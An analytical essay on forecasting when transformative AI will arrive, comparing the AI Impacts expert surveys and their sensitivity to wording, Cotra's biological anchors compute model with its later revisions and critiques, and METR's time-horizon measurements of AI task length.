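Without a long price series, a forecaster can ask specialists for dates. At the RAND Corporation, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts when to expect advances in fields such as automation, and published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for the extreme ones, and then answer again. RAND researchers later tried the method on questions with checkable answers, such as almanac facts and short-range predictions. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy improved from round to round where it could be checked. Those checks are weak evidence of how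 well the method predicts dates decades ahead, and a panel can converge on a wrong date.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Unlike Delphi panellists, its respondents answer once and never see each other's answers. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts added four more in 2023.

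*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines the main threshold, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It covers only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them, and assumes that science continues without major disruption. A second threshold, *full automation of labor*, applies the same test to occupations.

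| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table's 2026 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

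Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, over eight years. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the surveys. The forecast arrival date moved 19 years earlier, and nearly all of that shift came after 2022.

Other surveys use the same term for different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050. Because the definitions differ, these earlier dates don't necessarily show that experts became more pessimistic before 2016.

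With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not responded. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

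The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The biases that AI Impacts could measure are small compared with the effects of wording.

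### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to those three points. Gamma distributions are right-skewed curves for waiting times, and they include the exponential curve that results from a constant hazard. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, so it usually passes near the three points rather than through them.

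They then average the curves by taking, for each future year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that HLMI will be feasible by then. The 50% date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, the mean reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. An exponential curve with a median of 24 years passes through almost the same points, so up to 2047 the average resembles a constant hazard of about 3% a year.

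The average forecast may match few respondents' own views. If one person in ten were certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive within four years, and everyone else gave that no chance, the average would show a 10% chance. The early part of the average curve may therefore come mostly from a minority who expect HLMI very soon.

Respondents disagree widely. In each of the first three surveys, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2016 the 50% date was 30 years away for the first group and 74 years away for the second. Individual opinions had not converged by 2023. The confidence band around that year's average is narrower than the one for 2022 only because a larger sample measures the average more precisely.

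### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two forms of question to answer throughout. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* form, they gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Whether a survey asks for years or probabilities shouldn't matter to someone with a settled distribution. Suppose a person's beliefs match an exponential curve with a median of 24 years. Asked how many years it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, they would answer about 4, 24 and 80. Asked for the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years, they would answer about 25%, 44% and 76%. Both sets of answers fit the same curve.

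Respondents asked for probabilities gave much later dates than those asked for years. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2057 (34 years away) among those asked for probabilities and 2040 (17 years away) among those asked for years. Respondents asked for probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends partly on the decision to give both forms of the question equal weight.

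Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. People may be reluctant to give extreme answers on either scale. When asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, they may name an earlier year than their beliefs imply, which makes the curve too early. When asked for the chance within 50 years, they may name a lower probability than their beliefs imply, which makes the curve too late.

The fixed-years form also has to rely on extrapolation when the threshold is far away. The 2023 survey's date for full automation of labor was 93 years ahead, but the last question usually covered only the next 50 years. Many respondents' answers did not reach 50%, so their 50% dates came from extending the fitted curve.

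Small differences in those answers can move the median date by half a century, and few people can say whether they mean 1% or 4%. Suppose two people both give a 20% chance of arrival within 50 years. The first also gives 4% within 10 years and 9% within 20, which is close to an exponential curve with a median about 155 years away. The second gives 1% and 4%, which fits a gamma curve with a rising hazard and a median about 102 years away.

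### Every task or every occupation

The second wording experiment produced a larger gap. AI Impacts again split respondents at random, asking some about HLMI and others about full automation of labor. Full automation arrives when machines could do every job without human help, better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the question is whether such machines could be built.

In 2016, respondents put full automation 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

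Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They had also just estimated dates for four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about these jobs may have made them notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind, in which case the later date might reflect more careful thought. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

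In a third approach, they asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the calculation assumes a steady pace and each person judged a single area, while HLMI won't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

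Press reports usually give the HLMI date alone. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts acknowledged that its headline figure for the 2022 survey, 2059, was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. A reader who sees only "2042" for the newest survey cannot tell that the same survey also produced a date of 2098.

The way the answers are summarised also affects the date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey the median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The 50% median gives a date of 2116, twenty years earlier than the date from the averaged curves. Part of that difference may come from the form of the question, since the medians cover only respondents who were asked for a number of years.

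### Whether experts differ from non-experts

An older paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), seemed to offer a simpler reason to distrust experts' dates. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to 1950. More than a third put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', which suggested that expertise added nothing.

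In 2016 Grace reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts regrouped the predictions, it found that people working specifically on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. That difference doesn't show who is right, because people who believe AGI is close have more reason to work on it and may have been optimistic before they became experts.

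After the correction, Breezy Scroll, a news site, repeated the original claim in a stronger form, reporting in its coverage of the 2023 survey that experts had been no more accurate than the public. The 2012 comparison could not have shown this even without the error, because every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, whoever made it, and nobody can yet score the rest. The correction removes one argument against experts, but it isn't evidence that their dates are accurate.

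A separate finding is that forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead. The newest AI Impacts date, 18 years ahead, falls within that range, which might suggest that researchers are repeating a stock answer. If so, AI researchers as a group adopted it only recently, since the averages in 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 37 years ahead.

### Levels and changes

The wording experiments suggest that most respondents have no settled distribution and work out an answer when someone asks. The gap between 17 and 34 years is better evidence for this than the more famous gap between tasks and occupations, which may arise because people understand those two thresholds differently. The groups that gave the 17- and 34-year answers read the same definition of HLMI, and because AI Impacts assigned people at random, the groups should have held much the same opinions.

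Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues use this figure to argue that the survey did not mainly attract people with strong views on the subject, but it also means that few respondents had thought carefully about the date they gave.

Even when individual answers are unsettled, their average can be more accurate than most of them, because independent errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. But if a question pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, a larger sample won't remove the error. AI Impacts nearly quadrupled its sample between 2022 and 2023, and asking for years rather than probabilities still moved the date by 17 years.

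Comparing surveys that use the same wording partly avoids this problem. If the wording distorts the answers in the same way each time, the distortion cancels out. The 2026 review of forecasting methods makes the similar point that repeated questions can show how experts respond to events such as the release of a new model.

The changes since 2022 fit this argument well. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated time remaining fell by about 35% for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and full automation (from 142 years to 93), although the date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. In the 2024 survey, the remaining time fell again, by 25% for HLMI and 20% for full automation. The wording seems to multiply the time remaining by a roughly constant factor, and if so, the percentage change means more than the number of years.

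The shift from 2022 to 2023 was also unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant for both thresholds among respondents asked to answer in years. Adding four venues doesn't explain it either, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

The direction of change before 2022 is unclear. From 2016 to 2022, the time remaining fell by 18% for HLMI but rose by 18% for full automation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of 524 researchers in late 2019, which gave a 50% date of 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every human task. That survey also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Only the answers to the HLMI question support the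 claim that researchers have steadily brought their dates forward since 2016.

The surveys also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the dates for these show a similar pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that shift may come from the method, because AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks, including any that AI could already do, and the fitted curves put no probability on past dates. A task that a laboratory had already completed would therefore get a date slightly in the future in every survey, and that date would move later each time.

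A change between surveys is a change in opinion, which may respond to publicity as well as to evidence. ChatGPT and two widely reported open letters on AI risk came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys can't separate the effect of seeing a more capable system from the effect of the publicity around it.

The forecasts for specific tasks will eventually provide a better test, because many of them can be checked within a few years. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. That order looked doubtful within a year, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

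## The biological anchors report: a date computed from a model

The researchers in these surveys did not have to explain how they arrived at their dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. The report calculates a date from explicit assumptions, so a reader who rejects one can change it and see how far the date moves.

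According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to the report, Cotra counts a trained model as transformative AI (TAI) if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation gives the date when a developer could afford the computation to train such a model. Someone would still have to build it and put it to work. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), a critique of the report, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that this could take up to four years.

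Cotra focused on computation partly because researchers can count it, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and partly because it seemed to be the main bottleneck. Many of the algorithms behind recent AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale.

### How much computation it would take

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The anchors are several reasonable answers to that question.

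| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
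| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. These weights come from Epoch AI. Hobbhahn's critique swaps two of them, giving 20% to the short horizon and 15% to the long one. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

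Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They start from the number of operations the brain performs each second and assume that the model needs about as many to process the same amount of data. Cotra then estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that power would have, and used measured scaling laws to work out how many pieces of training data it would need.

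The last ingredient is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that judges whether sentences are true, this might be the length of a sentence, while for one that plans business strategy it could be years of events. Cotra considered everything from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and named this as her largest source of uncertainty. (It is a property of training, unlike the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures in finished systems.)

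Cotra gave the extreme anchors little weight. The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that a training run like that of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, would already have produced transformative AI. The evolution anchor assumed an average of 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

### What a developer could afford

The second step was to forecast how much computation a developer could pay for. Cotra assumed that the amount a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, until the price had fallen by a factor of a million. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result.

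Multiplying these trends gives the growth of *effective compute*, the computation used in training times the gain from better algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation required every 2.5 years, the yearly factors are 1.32 for price, 1.41 for spending and 1.32 for algorithms, so effective compute grows about 2.5x a year. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, as developers rapidly increased their spending.

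The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is then the share of the first distribution that lies below the amount of compute a developer can pay for that year. For example, the equivalent of 10³⁴ FLOP is above the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together hold 30% of the weight.

The model gave about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and its 80% interval ran from 2031 to some time after 2100. She thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance later in the century, because researchers might find other routes. She released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the key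 graphs on social media.

### Two revisions

Two years later Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Part of the ten-year shift came about because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative. She also thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected.

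Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the model to include a feedback effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). In Cotra's version, AI contributes nothing until it crosses the threshold. In Davidson's, AI that can do part of human work attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so AI reaches the threshold sooner.

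Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 2.5x a year, that increase would take ten years. The feedback shortened the model's median to three years, according to the abstract on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Scott Alexander reports that the overall median date moved from 2053 to 2043, while others give about 2040 for Davidson's central case.

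### Checking the inputs

Nobody can score these dates yet, but several years of data now exist on the inputs. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) relies mainly on Epoch AI's measurements of how fast training runs had grown and algorithms had improved. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an article on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's original report.

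Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3x more efficient each year, and Epoch measured about 3x. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Alexander says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year and it actually grew 10.7x. Crox's figures for Davidson's model show a wider gap, with about 2.5x expected and 12x measured. Alexander's expected rate may be higher because Cotra forecast faster growth before 2025.

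These rates lead to very different dates. The gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's anchors was about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (expected, according to Crox) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6x (expected, according to Alexander) | 21.6 | 2042 |
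| 8.3x (3.6x with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7x (measured, according to Alexander) | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date from 2042 to 2033, and correcting the rest moves it only one more year. On Crox's figures, algorithms explain about half of the error in the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, compared with about three quarters on Alexander's figures. The 2.5x rate gives a date much closer to the report's actual median than the 3.6x rate does, which suggests that it better describes Cotra's long-run assumptions.

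The measured rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI has since estimated that the computation used to train frontier language models grows about 5x a year, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* again gives a yearly gain of about 3x from better techniques and data. Together these rates imply growth of 15x a year, which would close the gap in 10.2 years.

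The growth also may not last. Crox thinks developers can keep increasing computation at the current pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train the next generation of systems. But if growth fell from 10.7x to 3.6x in 2030, the date would move only from 2032 to 2033, because most of the gap would already have closed.

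### Why the algorithms estimate was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems from different years until they matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could optimise more easily for a narrow benchmark than for a transformative model that nobody had built.

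Alexander points to later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while there was still a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

In the Astral Codex Ten discussion of the article, one reader suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have settled the date in advance. If so, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to adjust some other input until the date looked reasonable again. The reader noted that she had said her 2022 revisions came mostly from thinking and conversation rather than from events. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one usable study, and that rounding its rate up instead of down would still have given a date far too late.

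The arithmetic partly supports him. The fastest general estimate Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months. With the other trends behind the 3.6x figure unchanged, that would have closed the gap in 2037, about halfway between 2042 and 2032. But Hernandez and Brown, whose study she relied on most, had also found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems, as a reader pointed out under her 2022 update. Some evidence for a higher rate was therefore available, though it was thin. None of this can rule out social pressure, but a forecaster's later changes of mind are weak evidence for it.

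### Uncertainty inside the model

Cotra gave the required computation a very wide distribution but treated the growth rates as fixed trends. Hobbhahn objected that the rates of improvement in chips and algorithms were "static point estimates" and should have been distributions that change over time. Alexander agreed that this made the output overconfident. He noted that the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts common in February 2026.

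A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. In it, a forecaster in 2020 expects a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6x a year. The 80% intervals are nine to fifteen orders of magnitude for the gap and 1.8x to 7.2x a year for growth, which is half to twice the central estimate. The two errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and the true growth rate is constant over time.

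| What is uncertain | 10% chance, years after 2020 | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 0% |
| The gap only | 16.2 | 21.6 | 27.0 | 1% |
| The growth rate only | 14.0 | 21.6 | 47.0 | 3% |
| Both | 12.8 | 21.6 | 48.2 | 7% |

The 80% interval is eleven years wide when only the gap is uncertain and thirty-three years wide when only the growth rate is. An error in the growth rate repeats every year, as an error in the estimated trend did in the forecasts of solar costs. Most of the widening is on the late side, because halving the growth rate adds far more years than doubling it removes.

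This supports Hobbhahn's criticism but also shows the limits of his remedy. Even with both inputs uncertain, the chance of closing the gap within twelve years is only 7%. A forecaster working from the published estimates would probably have used a narrower distribution for growth than the one used here. Hobbhahn's most aggressive version assumed that algorithmic efficiency would at best double every year, still well short of 3x. He got a median of 2032 by also shifting weight toward the smaller anchors and assuming that AI would need less processing power than the brain.

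### The other sensitive input

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that the results of Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, a developer can eventually afford almost any amount the model says is needed. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single study of image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

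Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two inputs could decide the result. The evidence so far supports both judgments. The forecast of chip prices was among the better ones, while the input he mentioned in passing produced the largest known error.

Crox's work suggests that the second such input is the computation required. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but the new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date further, to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's figure of about 2030 is an average across several scenarios.

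The lower requirement has a much weaker basis than the growth rates. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that the best of them had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude, and worked out where 100% would fall. To support the 2.5% figure, he cites tests in which AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for the same engineering tasks. He calls the lower requirement the more debatable of his two changes, and says that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the results substantially.

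Alexander plays down the anchors because the differences between them matter little across twelve orders of magnitude. How much they matter depends on the growth rate. At 10.7x a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about one year. At 2.5x, it moves the date by two and a half years, so Crox's cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude brings the date forward by about nine years, by simple calculation. The anchors therefore matter more to anyone who expects growth to slow sharply.

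### The objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky rejected the report's approach altogether, according to Alexander's 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*. He argued that the amount of computation in the brain is not a useful guide to how much a machine needs. He also expected progress to come from new paradigms, which a steady rate of algorithmic improvement could not represent. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but many people could by 1920. He concluded that Cotra's date was too late, because researchers who found that the current approach would take until the 2050s would look for a faster one.

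Alexander's later article partly defends Cotra, arguing that her riskiest assumptions have held up. Progress since 2020 has come largely from larger training runs, effective compute has remained a useful measure, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. On his account, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought but wrong about the reason, which was that the existing paradigm improved faster than expected. Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two numbers produces a date that looks reasonable today, but he accepts that the average of the anchors may be sensible only by luck.

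A reply on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 disputes both parts of this defence. It argues that averaging several guesses helps only if each has some connection to the truth, and that the nematodes in the evolution anchor suggest this one had none. Even if the highest and lowest anchors happen to cancel out, that is no reason to trust the middle ones. The reply also counts reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer a question, as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. They sped up progress in a way that a model based on training computation leaves out. One commenter answered that the gain was perhaps two years, because long answers soon cost more than human labour.

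The evidence supports Yudkowsky on direction, since Cotra's date looks too late compared with what forecasters now expect. But transformative AI has not arrived, a caveat that applies to all these retrospectives, and her distribution already allowed some chance of arrival before 2030. The data have refuted her growth rate, but not her date. Neither side said in advance what would count as a new paradigm, so each can cite reasoning models as support for its own account. Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors is also unresolved, because nobody yet knows how much computation the threshold requires. If Crox's estimate is right, the requirement is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor and less than a hundredth of her medium-horizon one.

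### Uncertainty about the model

Widening the input ranges accounts only for uncertainty that the model can represent. Holden Karnofsky pointed out on his blog, Cold Takes, that transformative AI could arrive much earlier or later for reasons the model leaves out. Some crucial tasks might lack good training data, or trial and error might never be enough to learn them. A breakthrough in algorithm design, on the other hand, could remove the need for most of the training.

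One way to allow for this is to give the model a weight below 100% and decide what to believe if it is wrong. Doubt about the model doesn't by itself favour early or late dates, because its effect depends on that second judgement. Suppose the chance of arrival before 2030 is 8% according to the model, and a forecaster gives 60% weight to the model and 40% to the possibility that it leaves out something important. If the chance would be 20% in that case, the combined forecast is 12.8%. If the missing factor is more likely to be an obstacle and the chance is only 5%, the combined forecast is 6.8%.

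Kokotajlo opposed averaging Cotra's model with others. In a comment on the draft report, he compared her model to a climate model, and simple extrapolation to reading a trend off past temperatures. He thought people should build their timelines from versions of her model, changing the inputs they disagreed with and adding what was missing. He already believed the required computation was probably much lower than she estimated and might fall faster than she projected.

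In a later comparison by Epoch AI, a weighted average of Cotra's model and several others had a median of 2089, compared with 2052 for hers alone, and still gave only an 8% chance of arrival before 2030. The other models gave a lower chance by then than hers did, so adding them widened the forecast only on the late side. Two judgement-based forecasts in the same comparison, from Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave 29% and 28%.

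## METR's time horizon: extending a measured trend to a date

Cotra had to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need, because nobody had built one. A forecaster can avoid that estimate by measuring what existing AI systems can do and extending the trend, as Farmer and Lafond did with the price of solar panels. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests new AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the leading models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

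### From timed tasks to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

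An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person. The fit finds the h and β that best match each model's results. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

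Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85. The model's predicted chance of success is then 91% on a one-hour task and less than 2% on a 2,000-hour task, which is roughly a year of work for one person.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system takes to do them. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks results, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had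 mixed results on the rest.

### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
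| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows come from the table that METR (2026) published in January with the new suite. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

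METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That value is not in the table because it comes from a different set of tasks.

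### Why the starting year matters

METR has published several doubling times for the same trend.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR did not retest the pre-2023 models, so the newer figure for 2019 uses their old values. Later readings are around four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

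Each figure comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. A line that starts in 2019 averages the slower early years with the faster recent ones. The line from 2024 is the right one to extend if the pace changed permanently around then, but the longer record is a better guide if the recent speedup is temporary.

The recent data can't show whether the trend has accelerated, because they cover few models and each model's estimate has a wide interval. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, six months apart, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time would be more than ten months if the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, and about six weeks if it were at the top. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since METR's errors for different models are correlated. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting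 harder to measure AI performance*, concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also distinguishes a trend over several years, which is visible, from one over a few months, which is obscured by noise.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite cut METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt used the original suite and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

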